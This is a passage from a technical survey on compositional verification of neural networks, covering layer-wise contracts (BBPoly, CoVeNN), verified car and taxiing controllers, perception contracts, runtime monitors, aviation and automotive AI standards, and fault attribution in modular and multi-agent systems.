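Its true maximum is 5. Substituting layer by layer gives an upper limit of 5.5, and using the block's summary instead gives 6. The limits differ because $b$ raises one of the block's outputs and lowers the other. In layer-by-layer substitution, these effects partly cancel before $b$ is replaced with a bound. The summary bounds the two outputs separately, so it allows $b$ to be large in one and small in the other, much as separate ranges did for the two copies of $x$.

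BBPoly was much faster than DeepPoly on deep networks. On an 18-layer ResNet with 558,000 units, DeepPoly took about 41 hours for one image, while BBPoly averaged 54 minutes. A variant that expresses every summary directly in terms of the network's inputs averaged 16 minutes and reduced peak memory from 20.6 to 11.4 gigabytes. Both versions proved 29 of 46 images robust. These times are for ordinary processors, and a version of DeepPoly for graphics processors (GPUs) could already analyse networks of this size without cutting them.

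The loss of precision varied a lot. On one convolutional network for CIFAR-10, BBPoly halved the running time and at one noise level proved 42 images robust instead of 46. It lost much more precision on a nine-layer network for handwritten digits. The table shows how many images were proved robust, out of the 97 that this network classified correctly.

| Largest change per pixel | DeepPoly | Blocks of 3 layers | Blocks of 4 | Blocks of 5 |
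|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 92 | 74 | 83 | 88 |
| 0.010 | 67 | 18 | 29 | 37 |
| 0.015 | 29 | 3 | 6 | 9 |

Cutting this network into blocks saved less than a fifth of the running time, which did not make up for the proofs that were lost. Larger blocks preserved more of the proofs and were usually slightly faster. If a verifier can handle a whole network, it is therefore probably better not to cut it.

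### How CoVeNN finds the contracts

*Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Duong, Shriver and colleagues, 2025) applies the full assume-guarantee method to networks cut by layers. Its tool, CoVeNN, determines where to cut the network and what each part's contract should be. An existing verifier, either α,β-CROWN or NeuralSAT (which came fourth in the 2026 competition), does the proofs.

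The main aim was to save memory. Modern verifiers run on GPUs, which usually have less memory than the rest of the computer, and they stop with an error when the GPU's memory is full. Duong and colleagues used a GPU with 24 gigabytes, the same amount available to ten of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition.

CoVeNN tries to cut the network at the inputs of layers, because existing verifiers handle the resulting parts well, and where few values cross, so that the contract covers fewer values. It also tries to cut late and keep each part as large as the verifier can manage, so that it makes as few cuts as possible. Each contract gives a lower and an upper limit for every value that crosses the cut.

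The verifier can always compute valid limits by over-approximation, but they are often too loose for the later layers to meet the specification. When they are, CoVeNN tries to tighten them. In the paper's example, the network has two inputs, one between −2 and 2 and the other between −1 and 1, and its first output must be larger than its second. Two values, $u$ and $v$, cross the cut.

| Source of the limits | $u$ | $v$ | Proved for the early layers? |
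|---|---|---|---|
| Over-approximation | −5 to 5 | −10 to 10 | Yes |
| Most extreme values found by sampling | −2 to 2 | −4 to 4 | No |
| In between | −3 to 3 | −5 to 5 | No |
| Corrected after the failed proof | −4 to 4 | −7 to 7 | Yes |

The proof about the later layers fails with the over-approximation, so CoVeNN searches for inputs that push $u$ and $v$ as high and as low as possible. This search can miss more extreme values, so the limits it finds are likely to be too narrow. CoVeNN therefore proposes limits between those and the over-approximation's.

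The verifier can't prove the proposed limits, but CoVeNN can use the failed attempt to correct them. When the verifier tries to prove that $u$ is at least −3, it may fall short by 1 and prove only that $u$ is at least −4, so CoVeNN uses −4 as the new limit. The corrected limits are valid for the early layers and tight enough for the later ones, which completes the proof.

In a larger network, CoVeNN tightens only the values with the widest ranges, typically 128 at a time, and runs up to four rounds. Duong and colleagues proved that the method is sound if the underlying verifier is. The method isn't complete, because the limits may never become tight enough. It also never reports that a specification is false, because a counterexample for the later layers might start from values that satisfy the limits but that no real input produces, as with the two unequal copies of $x$.

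### What CoVeNN proved

Duong and colleagues tested CoVeNN on seven networks with 20 specifications each. Four were ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, and their specifications required local robustness. The other three were autoencoders, which compress an image into a smaller set of numbers and then reconstruct it. Their specifications limited how far the reconstruction could be from the original image when the input changed slightly. The table shows how many of the 20 specifications each method proved with NeuralSAT as the verifier.

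| Network | Layers | Parts | NeuralSAT alone | CoVeNN without tightening | CoVeNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, basic | 20 | 1–2 | 3 | 3 | 20 |
| Autoencoder, wide | 20 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| Autoencoder, deep | 28 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| ResNet, 6 blocks | 20 | 1 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| ResNet, 12 blocks | 38 | 2 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| ResNet, 18 blocks | 56 | 2 | 0 | 9 | 18 |
| ResNet, 36 blocks | 110 | 3 | 0 | 13 | 13 |
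| Total | | | 14 | 45 | 95 |

Cutting the networks raised the number of specifications proved from 14 to 45, and tightening the limits raised it to 95. α,β-CROWN proved 11 specifications on its own, and CoVeNN proved 59 when using it as the verifier. Most of the gap between 59 and 95 comes from the autoencoders. Duong and colleagues suspect the cause is α,β-CROWN's limited support for one kind of layer in those networks and a lack of expert tuning.

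The nearly sevenfold difference between 95 and 14 depends heavily on the choice of networks. Duong and colleagues deliberately looked for problems that existing tools could not handle. On the smallest ResNet, which fitted into memory, CoVeNN made no cuts and proved as many specifications as NeuralSAT alone. In a separate test with ten specifications per network, the two also proved equal numbers on networks of up to nine blocks. With 12 or more blocks, both ordinary verifiers ran out of memory on every specification, while CoVeNN proved between six and eight of the ten.

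These results show that cutting a network into parts can make proofs possible where a whole-network verifier can't run, but not that it speeds up proofs that were already possible. The clearest gain here was in memory, whereas the usual argument for separate verification is that each part has fewer combinations of on and off units to consider.

CoVeNN's main drawback was the time it took. Duong and colleagues acknowledge that it adds some work, though they don't consider the extra time excessive. Each specification was allowed one hour, and on the deep autoencoder, 15 of the 20 attempts were still tightening limits when time ran out. Tightening more values in each round didn't necessarily help. CoVeNN proved 83 specifications when it tightened 64 values at a time and 95 with 128, but only 91 or 92 with 256, because the extra proofs used up the time. The researchers compared these settings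 on the same 140 problems, so 95 may be slightly optimistic, but even the worst setting proved about six times as many as NeuralSAT alone.

The tools in the study left 42 of the 140 specifications unsettled. Some of those may be false, and others may be true but too hard to prove with limits on individual values.

The networks were also small by current standards. The 36-block ResNet has 110 layers and about a million units, but only 706,000 parameters. VGGNet16 has about 200 times as many parameters, but some of its specifications allowed changes to only one pixel.

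### Saving memory without cutting the proof

If memory is the main obstacle, other solutions may work better than contracts. Vorobyov and Ilyushin split a network's weights between two GPUs and assembled each layer's weights only when the verifier needed them. This reduced peak memory by 34–39% on wide networks and produced exactly the same bounds as a single GPU. Splitting the weights helped less during branch and bound, because most of the memory then held adjustable values that the verifier keeps for each unit.

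One multi-GPU verifier does not give each GPU its own group of layers. It traces bounds backwards from the output through the whole network, so the GPUs would have had to exchange full sets of weights at every step. CoVeNN avoids this exchange because the bounds at a cut serve as the input bounds for the next part, and the backward calculation can stop there. Stopping at the cut loses any relations between the values that cross it.

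*Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports a verifier that needed on average 1.3 times less peak GPU memory than the library underlying α,β-CROWN, and 4.5 times less than another tool. Such savings don't require contracts, so they are worth trying first, but they may not be enough for very deep networks. The ordinary verifiers in Duong and colleagues' test ran out of memory at 12 blocks, so a 1.3-fold reduction would probably not have been enough for 36. Using the computer's main memory instead didn't work either. On a machine with 128 gigabytes, the operating system stopped the verifiers, or a single pass took more than half an hour.

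The *Ising Solvers* paper proposes another way to split a network between layers, so that the problem fits on hardware with a limited number of on/off variables. An ordinary method bounds the outputs of the early layers, and the hardware handles only the later ones. As in CoVeNN's initial step, the result is sound but incomplete. The paper doesn't test this split in its main experiments.

### Cuts for proof and cuts by meaning

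CoVeNN's parts aren't modules in the sense of having their own subtasks. No one could name the job that the first 40 layers of a ResNet do, and an engineer can't learn what a value represents from a contract such as "this value lies between −4 and 4". The proof doesn't need that information, so the parts can be easier to prove correct without being easier to understand.

CoVeNN computes the contracts for the inside of a network, which partly answers the objection that people can't write them because the numbers there mean so little to them. An earlier tool, Prophecy, also looked for statements about a network's inner layers, using patterns of which units are on and off. According to Duong and colleagues, the computation Prophecy needs grows exponentially with the number of units, and a person has to choose the layer.

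A cut made for proof should have few values crossing it and leave parts that fit into memory, while a cut by meaning should give each part a subtask that someone can specify. Lee and colleagues point out that verification researchers generally don't ask whether a network can be divided in a way that preserves its meaning. Lee and colleagues' own division, with one part per class, can be inconvenient for a verifier because the scores may rise and fall together, as in the cat and dog example. Cutting the same network between layers would avoid comparing separately bounded scores.

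Cutting a network by meaning makes its contracts easier to reuse. The contract of a two-bit parity module holds wherever the module appears, but CoVeNN's limits hold only for one image and its slightly altered versions, so each new image needs a new set. *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification* (2021) describes a partial remedy. If the possible values at some layer for one image lie within the range already proved safe for another, the proof about the remaining layers covers both. The researchers found that this happens for many pairs of input regions, including some where neither region contains the other.

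The same difference appears when engineers repair a network. If they retrain a parity module, they only need to prove its contract again. If they retrain the early layers of a ResNet, they could likewise recheck only those layers, provided that the new layers respect the old limits. But nothing in training keeps thousands of unnamed values within limits that a verifier chose for one image, and engineers would have to check this for every image they had verified.

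If a network is split by meaning and the result only approximates the original, one more proof must connect the two. The *Ising Solvers* paper gives a rule for networks simplified by removing weights. Suppose that for every altered version of an image, each score in the simplified network is within $\tau$ of the same score in the original. If the correct class always leads by more than $2\tau$ in the simplified network, it also wins in the original. With $\tau = 0.5$, for example, a lead of 1.2 in the simplified network guarantees a lead of at least 0.2 in the original. The rule would apply to Lee and colleagues' modules too, but their experiments measured only how often the labels agreed, so someone would still have to prove a value of $\tau$ that holds for all the altered inputs.

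Dividing a network at a single point can sometimes both make verification easier and separate parts with recognisable jobs. An autoencoder, for example, has a narrow middle layer that holds the compressed image. Few values pass through this layer, and the layers before it compress the image while those after it reconstruct it. Systems that combine a neural network with conventional software often have a similar boundary. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) uses this boundary to separate a proof about the network from a proof about the physical system around it.

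## Certifying learned components inside control systems

When a network steers a vehicle, its commands move the vehicle and so change the sensor readings it receives next. A specification such as "the car never hits a wall" covers this whole loop, so a verifier has to analyze the network, the sensors and the vehicle's motion together. It can over-approximate where the vehicle could be after one step and use the result as the starting point for the next, but the errors compound. If each step made the set of possible positions 10% too wide, the set would be nearly 14,000 times its true width after 100 steps.

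### One track segment at a time

Dividing a long journey into short ones limits the slack. Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues did this in *Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers* (2021) for a simulated F1/10, a small robot racing car that measures its distance from the walls with laser beams (LiDAR). They built tracks from straights and from left and right turns of 90 or 120 degrees. They call each of these five kinds of segment a mode, and each mode has its own controller, a small network that sets the steering.

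The proof follows Hoare logic, a method for proving programs correct. In Hoare logic, $\{P\}\, S\, \{Q\}$ means that if condition $P$ holds before program $S$ runs, condition $Q$ holds afterwards. If $\{P\}\, S\, \{Q\}$ and $\{Q\}\, T\, \{R\}$ are both true and $P$ holds at the start, then $R$ holds after running $S$ and then $T$. This is the same assume-guarantee argument applied to stretches of time instead of modules.

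For each mode, Ivanov and colleagues define an entry region and an exit region, which are sets of positions, directions and speeds. They prove that a car starting anywhere in the entry region reaches the exit region without touching a wall, and that every exit region leads into the entry region of whatever segment comes next. Together, these results cover every track made of the five kinds of segment, however long and in any order. Because straights can have any length above a minimum, they prove that a car on a straight keeps returning to the same narrow range of positions between the walls as it moves forward.

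A program uses simulations to propose the regions. It starts with small boxes, and whenever a simulated car leaves one box and arrives outside the next, it enlarges the next box to include the car. It gives up if a box would have to include a starting point from which a car crashed. In a corridor 1.5 metres wide, the resulting boxes require the car to enter each segment between 75 and 83 centimetres from the left wall, pointing within about a quarter of a degree of straight ahead.

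The car can identify its segment only from laser readings, so another network, the mode predictor, chooses the controller. It can choose wrongly because the lasers reach five metres, and a sharp turn can look like a straight until the corner comes into range. Ivanov and colleagues' proof for each segment therefore covers the mode predictor together with every controller it might choose, rather than assuming a correct prediction. Because the proofs are divided by segment and not by network, an engineer who retrained one controller might have to redo the proofs for several modes.

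Their verifier, Verisig, succeeded for all five modes, but slowly. The researchers cut the entry region for each turn into 1,000 pieces. Each piece took 6 to 12 hours on average, depending on the turn, and some took more than 60. The four turns needed about 36,500 hours of computation, or about 19 days on an 80-core machine. Only about 5% of that time went on the networks. Much of the rest probably went on the car's motion and on the separate cases that arise when a laser beam could hit either of two walls.

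The parts were also easier to learn. Ivanov and colleagues trained one controller for each angle of right turn, mirrored them for left turns and used the 90-degree one on straights. Single networks trained on a whole track, with up to four times as many units per layer, never completed a lap safely. The researchers acknowledge that a larger network or different rewards during training might have worked. They also had to change the rewards for the separate controllers and repeat the process three or four times before the proof succeeded.

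The proof and the tests both cover a simulated car, not a physical one. The simulated car has a constant throttle and exact distance readings from 21 laser beams. The real car's sensor has 1,081 beams, and the verification work grows exponentially with the number of beams.

### An invariant and a bridge

Engineers can also avoid the build-up of slack by finding a set of states that the system never leaves. An invariant is a statement that is true in every state the system can reach. An inductive invariant can be checked one step at a time, because if it is true before a step, it is also true afterwards. The limit of 2 in the earlier feedback example was an inductive invariant.

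A counter starts at 0, goes up by 1 at each step and returns to 0 after 3. "The counter is never 5" is an invariant, but not an inductive one, because it allows 4, and the step after 4 gives 5. "The counter is between 0 and 3" is inductive because it is true at the start and every step preserves it. It also implies that the counter is never 5. Proving these three facts rules out 5 for any number of steps.

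The hardest part is usually showing that every step preserves the invariant. Zhou and Tripakis (2023), in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, make it easier by splitting each step in two: the network chooses an action, and then the environment responds. Between the two they put a statement $B$, which they call a bridge:

$$(V \wedge \text{network}) \Rightarrow B \quad\text{and}\quad (B \wedge \text{environment}) \Rightarrow V'.$$

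Here $V$ is the invariant before the step and $V'$ is the invariant after it. A network verifier handles the formula on the left, and a general-purpose solver handles the one on the right.

The bridge usually has to relate the network's output to its input. Suppose a network controls the counter, where an output of −1 means "add 1" and an output of 1 means "return to 0". The network correctly outputs −1 at 0, 1 and 2, and 1 at 3. If the bridge only limits the output to −1 or 1, it allows −1 at 3, which would take the counter to 4, and the proof fails. The proof succeeds if the bridge requires the correct output for each count. Separate ranges failed for the same reason in the earlier example with two copies of $x$.

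A program finds the bridge automatically. It starts with the whole region the invariant describes, and the network verifier computes limits on the network's outputs there. The solver then checks whether every output within those limits keeps the system in the region. If the solver can't show this, the program halves the region along each dimension and tries again on each piece. The finished bridge is a list of pieces, each with its own limits on the outputs.

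Zhou and Tripakis tested the method on a two-dimensional maze, in which a network moves a point and must keep it inside a safe rectangle. The table gives the time in seconds for two-layer networks, with a one-hour limit.

| Units per layer | Whole step at once | Split by a bridge |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 51.6 | 0.7 |
| 48 | 410 | 0.5 |
| 56 | 1,204 | 0.4 |
| 64 | over 3,600 | 0.8 |
| 1,024 | over 3,600 | 1.9 |

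In a version where the length of each move could vary, the split proofs took at most 5.2 seconds. Zhou and Tripakis say that splitting cut the time from hours or timeouts to seconds, although the longest unsplit run that finished took 50 minutes. Part of the gain comes from the split proofs also using the engine behind α,β-CROWN, whereas the unsplit proofs used only the general solver because network verifiers couldn't handle the environment's equations. But letting a specialised tool work on the network is a large part of the reason for splitting the proof.

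Halving a region along every dimension is practical here because the maze has only two coordinates, whereas an image has thousands of colour values. A person also has to propose the invariant. For one network with 128 units per layer, the proposed invariant was wrong, and the program found positions from which the point leaves the region in one step. This doesn't prove the network is unsafe, because the safe rectangle is slightly larger than the region and the point might never reach those positions.

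Safety alone is also a weak requirement, because a point that never moved would satisfy it. Ivanov and colleagues, by contrast, proved that their car finishes every segment.

### Contracts for a camera

The networks in these two studies receive distances or coordinates, which a formula can calculate from the vehicle's position. A camera's images are much harder to describe. TaxiNet, a network in an experimental Boeing system that keeps planes on the centre line of a taxiway, receives colour pictures of 360 by 200 pixels, or 216,000 numbers. No formula gives the picture for each position, because the same place looks different at dusk, in rain or through a dirty lens. As with the earlier pictures of dogs, nobody can write down which lists of numbers show a plane two metres left of the line, or a pedestrian. This makes it impossible to write a contract over pixels, however good the verifier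 is.

TaxiNet's outputs are easier to specify. It estimates how far the plane is from the centre line and at what angle it is pointing, and an ordinary controller uses these two numbers to steer. A contract can limit how far the estimates may be from the truth. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, explain how such a perception contract works. For each true state $x$, such as the vehicle's position and speed, it gives a set $M(x)$ of acceptable estimates. Two conditions must hold for every $x$ in a safe region $R$:

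$$h(x, e) \in M(x) \quad\text{and}\quad f(x, g(y)) \in R \;\text{ for every } y \in M(x).$$

Here $h(x, e)$ is the estimate that the camera and network produce in conditions $e$ (such as fog), $g$ is the controller, and $f$ gives the vehicle's next state. The condition on the left, conformance, requires every estimate to be acceptable. The condition on the right requires every acceptable estimate to keep the vehicle in the safe region, so $R$ is an inductive invariant.

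Researchers can prove the condition about the vehicle and controller, but they have only tested whether the learned parts conform to the perception contract. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) therefore describes such a contract as a specification for testing those parts. It applies the method to a plane landing on a runway and a drone flying through gates, and identifies conditions, such as a low sun, that could make the system unsafe.

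Testing supports only modest claims about a network's reliability. The dataset that Boeing provided for TaxiNet has 11,108 pictures. If a network made no unacceptable errors on that many independent test pictures, one could conclude with 95% confidence that its error rate is below about one in 3,700. At ten pictures a second, a network with an error rate just below that limit could still make an unacceptable error about every six minutes.

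Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, calculate which errors the rest of the system can tolerate. They replace the camera and the network with estimates that can take any value. A program then searches a simplified model of the controller and plane for sequences of estimates that would take the plane more than eight metres from the centre line or turn it more than 35 degrees. Ruling out those sequences gives the weakest assumption about the network that guarantees the plane stays safe in the model, so any network that violates it could make the plane unsafe there.

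In the coarsest version of the model, the plane is left of the line, on it or right of it, and it points left, straight or right, so there are nine possible estimates. If the plane is on the right and pointing right, it must turn left at once, and three of the nine estimates make the controller do so. The network is allowed to give any of the three, including "on the line, pointing right", which is wrong but harmless. If the plane is on the right and pointing straight, six of the nine estimates are acceptable, and the other three would make the controller turn the plane right.

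People can read and discuss rules like these, and Păsăreanu and colleagues report that their industrial partner uses them to help write requirements for the network. But the researchers consider it infeasible to prove that the real camera and network always satisfy the rules.

### Contracts with probabilities

A contract that must always hold cannot be used to measure the risk from a network that sometimes violates it, and TaxiNet makes many errors. When researchers grouped its outputs into five positions and three directions, it chose the correct position for 62% of the 11,108 pictures and the correct direction for 70%. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) therefore replaces the camera and network with a table of probabilities. When the plane was pointing straight, for example, TaxiNet's estimate was "straight" 67.5% of the time,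 "left" 30.4% and "right" 2.1%.

The researchers combined this table with models of the controller and the plane, then used software to calculate the probability that the plane leaves the taxiway within a given number of steps. A calculation for 30 steps took less than a tenth of a second. The size of the network doesn't affect the calculation, which uses only the table.

The answer depends on how well the pictures represent real operation. Păsăreanu and colleagues assume that the pictures are independent samples of the conditions the plane will meet, and that those conditions don't change. They also computed confidence intervals to allow for the limited number of pictures, but the calculation got no further than four steps in two hours.

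In the model, errors at successive steps are also independent once the plane's state is known. But a shadow on the taxiway could cause several wrong estimates in a row, much as fog could make several of a self-driving car's modules fail together. The real risk may therefore be higher than the calculated one.

*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) handles changing conditions by making a separate table for each. TaxiNet estimated the direction correctly for 91% of bright pictures but only 54% of dark ones. For a plane with at least a 90% chance of starting on the centre line and pointing straight, the calculated worst-case probability of straying too far from the line within 40 steps was 3% in bright light and 55% in the dark. A single table for all the pictures gave 31%, which greatly overstates the risk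 in bright light and understates it in the dark.

Watson and colleagues also extend Hoare logic to probabilities by adding a number ε, the highest acceptable probability of failure during one stretch of the journey. If every stretch that starts in condition $P$ also ends in $P$ unless it fails, and fails with probability at most ε, then the probability of failure over $k$ stretches is at most

$$1 - (1 - \varepsilon)^k.$$

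The lighting can change between stretches in any order, as long as ε covers every kind of lighting. With an ε of 1%, the limit is about 10% for ten stretches and 63% for 100. A useful guarantee for a long journey therefore requires a very small ε.

The tables can be too optimistic if the pictures happen to be easy. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) uses confidence intervals to build models of perception that, with high probability, don't understate the risk. Its tests include automatic emergency braking with a realistic object detector in a driving simulator. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) treats checking the guarantees in deployment as a separate part of the problem, since conditions there may differ from those in the original data.

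### Checking during operation

If engineers can't prove a contract in advance, they can check it while the system runs. Păsăreanu and colleagues turn their assumption about TaxiNet into a runtime monitor, a program that checks the estimates and stops the plane as soon as a sequence of them violates the assumption. They show that, in their model, the monitor always keeps the plane safe, however wrong the estimates are.

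This works even though the monitor doesn't receive the plane's true position, because the model is so simple. The plane starts on the centre line and each command has exactly one possible effect, so the commands alone determine where the plane is. The coarsest monitor has seven states, which match the seven combinations of position and direction that the model plane can reach. On a real taxiway, a gust of wind or a worn tyre could move the plane without the monitor detecting it, and the guarantee would no longer apply.

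The monitor can also stop the plane too often. The probability of this approaches 1 as the journey gets longer, but more slowly if the network is more accurate.

Another kind of monitor checks for patterns inside the network. In their probabilistic study, Păsăreanu and colleagues used patterns in TaxiNet's later layers that tend to accompany large errors. If a picture triggers such a pattern, the system takes another, and it stops the plane after a set number of failures in a row. About 82% of the pictures passed, and the network got the direction right for 76% of these, compared with 70% of all pictures. The calculated risk of leaving the taxiway also fell, but the calculation assumes that each picture's chance of passing is independent of earlier results. Under that assumption, if the limit is three failures, the probability that any three pictures in a row all fail and stop the plane is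 about 0.6%. In steady glare, however, if the first picture failed, the next two probably would too.

Miao and colleagues correct the estimate instead of stopping the vehicle. Their method uses the perception contract in reverse to find the true states that could have produced a given estimate, and the controller acts on the most dangerous one. Suppose the camera system estimates that the car ahead is 30 metres away, but in fog it can give this estimate for any true distance from 20 to 35 metres. The controller then brakes as if the distance were 20 metres.

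Miao and colleagues tested the correction on simulated cruise control in different weather and on different roads. Of 45 scenarios in which the uncorrected system became unsafe, the correction kept the car safe in 33, and journeys took only 2.8% longer on average. They attribute the 12 failures to estimates that violated the contract. A separate neural network learns from data which true states are possible, so its mistakes can undo the protection.

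### What the standards ask for

In conventional aviation software, engineers trace each piece of code back to a written requirement. They can't do this with a neural network, because its weights come from training data and no requirement explains any one of them. In 2019, SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aircraft, formed a joint committee to deal with such problems. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) explains why engineers can't reliably use the existing standards for AI.

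The committee has since drafted a standard, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. It covers the development and assurance of aircraft systems and equipment that use machine learning. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) described the draft as a process standard, so it concerns how engineers develop a system as well as how the finished system behaves. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target publication date.

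A mathematical proof may not be enough to satisfy such a standard. EUROCAE plans a separate analysis, targeted for mid-2027, of the gaps in ED-324 for reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error from rewards. Ivanov and colleagues trained their controllers this way, so even a fully verified controller of this kind might not yet have a clear route to approval.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU's AI Act. According to EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the proposal builds on the agency's guidance for Level 1 and Level 2 machine learning. Level 1 systems assist people, Level 2 systems work with them as a team, and Level 3 systems are more autonomous. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reported that a second proposal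 would follow in 2026 to apply the general framework to each area of aviation. When EASA (2026) presented its approach to aviation regulators from Asia and the Pacific in September 2026, it still described the specifications as a proposed amendment.

EASA's framework has four parts: an analysis of the system's trustworthiness, assurance of the AI, human factors, and measures to reduce the remaining safety risk. A runtime monitor could help reduce that risk. The framework also treats the learned component as a distinct part of the system, whose developers must define the conditions in which it is supposed to work, called its operational design domain. For TaxiNet, these might include daylight and a dry taxiway with visible markings.

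An operational design domain resembles the assumption in a contract, so evidence about a single component can support certification, but it doesn't replace evidence about the whole system. Aviation authorities approve aircraft and equipment, not networks by themselves. An engineer could prove that a plane stays on the taxiway if TaxiNet's errors remain within certain limits, and present tests of whether they do. The authority would still have to judge whether the tests were sufficient and whether the model of the plane was realistic.

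The International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 8800, on safety and AI in road vehicles, in December 2024. It extends two standards to AI components: ISO 26262, which covers faults in a car's electronics, and ISO 21448, which covers systems that work as designed but can't handle a situation. ISO 26262 already lets a supplier develop a component before knowing which car will use it. The supplier must record its assumptions about the car, and the carmaker must check them when installing the component. This is close to assume-guarantee reasoning, but it uses engineering evidence instead of proofs, and the carmaker must still show that the complete car is safe.

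## When correct parts make a faulty whole

A component can meet its supplier's specification and still make a car worse, which is one reason the carmaker has to test the complete car. Similarly, when a network's modules are trained on data, a fault may not belong to a single module, and a better module may not make a better system. This weakens a common argument for modular networks, made for example by Hridesh Rajan's laboratory, that engineers will be able to trace a fault to one module and replace it.

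### Finding the module at fault

*On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) studies a system that captions photographs. Its first module, the detector, lists words for what it recognises in the picture and scores each one. A language model that never receives the picture turns the words into 500 likely captions. A third module, the reranker, picks the caption that best fits the picture.

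One caption mentioned a blender that wasn't there. The detector listed "blender", but with a score of only 0.57. The language model built an implausible sentence around the word, and the reranker chose that sentence despite the low score. All three modules contributed to the mistake, so attributing it to any one of them would be arbitrary.

To find out which repair would help most, Nushi and colleagues paid people to correct each module's output, fed the corrections back into the system and asked people to judge the new captions. The table gives the share of satisfactory captions for 1,000 photographs.

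| What people corrected | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.8% |
| Detector, objects only | 69.1% |
| Detector, activities only | 57.1% |
| Detector, objects and activities | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% |
| All three modules | 86.9% |

Improving the reranker helped more than improving the detector, the opposite of what the system's designers had expected. Correcting the activities made the captions slightly worse, although the difference was seven photographs and could be chance. Even with the right verb, the language model sometimes produced nonsense such as "a woman holding an office".

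The study partly supports the case for modules. People could read and correct what the modules passed to each other, and correcting all of it cost only $1,850. But the researchers had to run the whole system to learn which repair mattered, because testing the modules separately would not have shown it.

Teams of language-model agents have the same problem. Each agent is a module with its own role, and the agents pass text to each other. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) describes a run in which a program correctly found that, of all US presidents' birthplaces, Braintree and Honolulu are the farthest apart. The next agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake ended up in the final answer.

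Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected failures from 127 multi-agent systems and tested automatic ways to assign blame. The best results were 53.5% for naming the right agent and 14.2% for naming the right step. BLADE, which checks how each agent used the information it received, averages 66.8% for agents and 57.6% for steps across five test sets. These averages overstate the progress, because three of the five sets contain errors that researchers inserted on purpose. The same model finds the right step 52.0% of the time when simply given the whole record of a run. On naturally occurring failures from one hand-built system, BLADE finds the right step only 31.0% of the time.

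Whether a module is at fault also depends on the input it received. If a self-driving car's perception module puts a cyclist in the wrong place, the prediction module will probably get the cyclist's path wrong too, even if it works correctly. *MoDitector* (2025) therefore evaluates predictions against a path shifted to match the perception error.

Checking each step works best when engineers have just changed something that used to work. *AgentEval* (2026) simulated updates to multi-agent workflows. Step-by-step checks caught 94% of the updates that made a workflow worse, and 88% of the alarms were correct. Tests of the final result alone needed four times as many cases for the same statistical power. In a pilot, the checks showed that a reworded instruction had damaged the step that looks up customers' accounts, and the team reversed the change within hours. The pilot's alarms were less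 clear-cut than the simulation's, though. Of 23 alarms, eight were genuine, 12 were borderline and three were false.

### When a repair makes the system worse

A module trained on another module's outputs learns to compensate for the other module's errors. Suppose a depth module reports every distance 10% too short, and a braking module trained on these reports has to brake 20 metres from an obstacle. It learns to brake when the reported distance falls to 18 metres. If engineers then correct the depth module, the car brakes at a true distance of 18 metres, which is two metres too late.

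The documentation may describe the number that the depth module passes to the braking module as a distance in metres, but the braking module learned to treat it as 90% of the distance. That meaning came from training, and retraining either module can change it. If the braking module has a formal contract that assumes accurate distances, a verifier will find that the module brakes too late, even before anyone changes the depth module.

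Retraining the braking module would solve this problem, but engineers would then have to repeat every test and proof about it. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Fixes That Fail*, looked at cases where retraining isn't enough. In a self-defeating improvement, one module gets better by its own measure, but a second module that uses its outputs gets worse, even after engineers retrain it to suit the first.

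Wu and colleagues trace this to several causes. The first module's measure may reward accuracy that the second doesn't need. The second module may be too simple to use the better outputs, for example if it can only separate two classes with a straight line and the better outputs require a curve. Or it may be able to use them only with more training examples than it has.

When two modules feed a third, improving one of them can also make the system worse if they no longer cover each other's errors. Suppose a car meets four equally common kinds of scene, containing an adult, a cyclist, a child or nobody. Detector A responds only to adults and cyclists, so it is right in 75% of scenes. Detector B responds only to children, so it is right in 50%. The car brakes if either detector responds, which is correct in every scene. Engineers then replace B with a detector that is right in 75% of scenes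 but responds only to adults and cyclists, as A does. The system's accuracy drops from 100% to 75% because the car no longer brakes for children. Retraining the final module cannot help, because it now receives the same inputs for a child as for an empty road.

The main experiment in the paper uses a more realistic system, which detects cars and pedestrians with two cameras mounted side by side. The first module estimates disparity, which is how far each point shifts between the two pictures. A fixed formula converts this to depth:

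$$\text{depth} = \frac{C}{\text{disparity}},$$

where $C$ depends on the cameras. If $C$ is 400, a disparity of 40 means that a point is 10 metres away, and a disparity of 10 means 40 metres. An estimate that is too low by 1 moves the near point by 26 centimetres and the distant point by 4.4 metres.

Wu and colleagues trained one version of this module to reduce errors in depth, which makes distant points count for more, and another to reduce errors in disparity. The disparity-trained version did better on the module's own test, with an average disparity error of 1.21 against 1.28. They then trained car and pedestrian detectors on each version's outputs. The table shows the detectors' average precision, a score out of 100 that is higher when a detector finds more objects with fewer false alarms. The last column shows their scores with the true disparities.

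| Detector | Original version | "Improved" version | True disparities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, Point-RCNN | 39.91 | 38.75 | 68.06 |
| Cars, Frustum PointNet | 33.64 | 32.78 | 55.46 |
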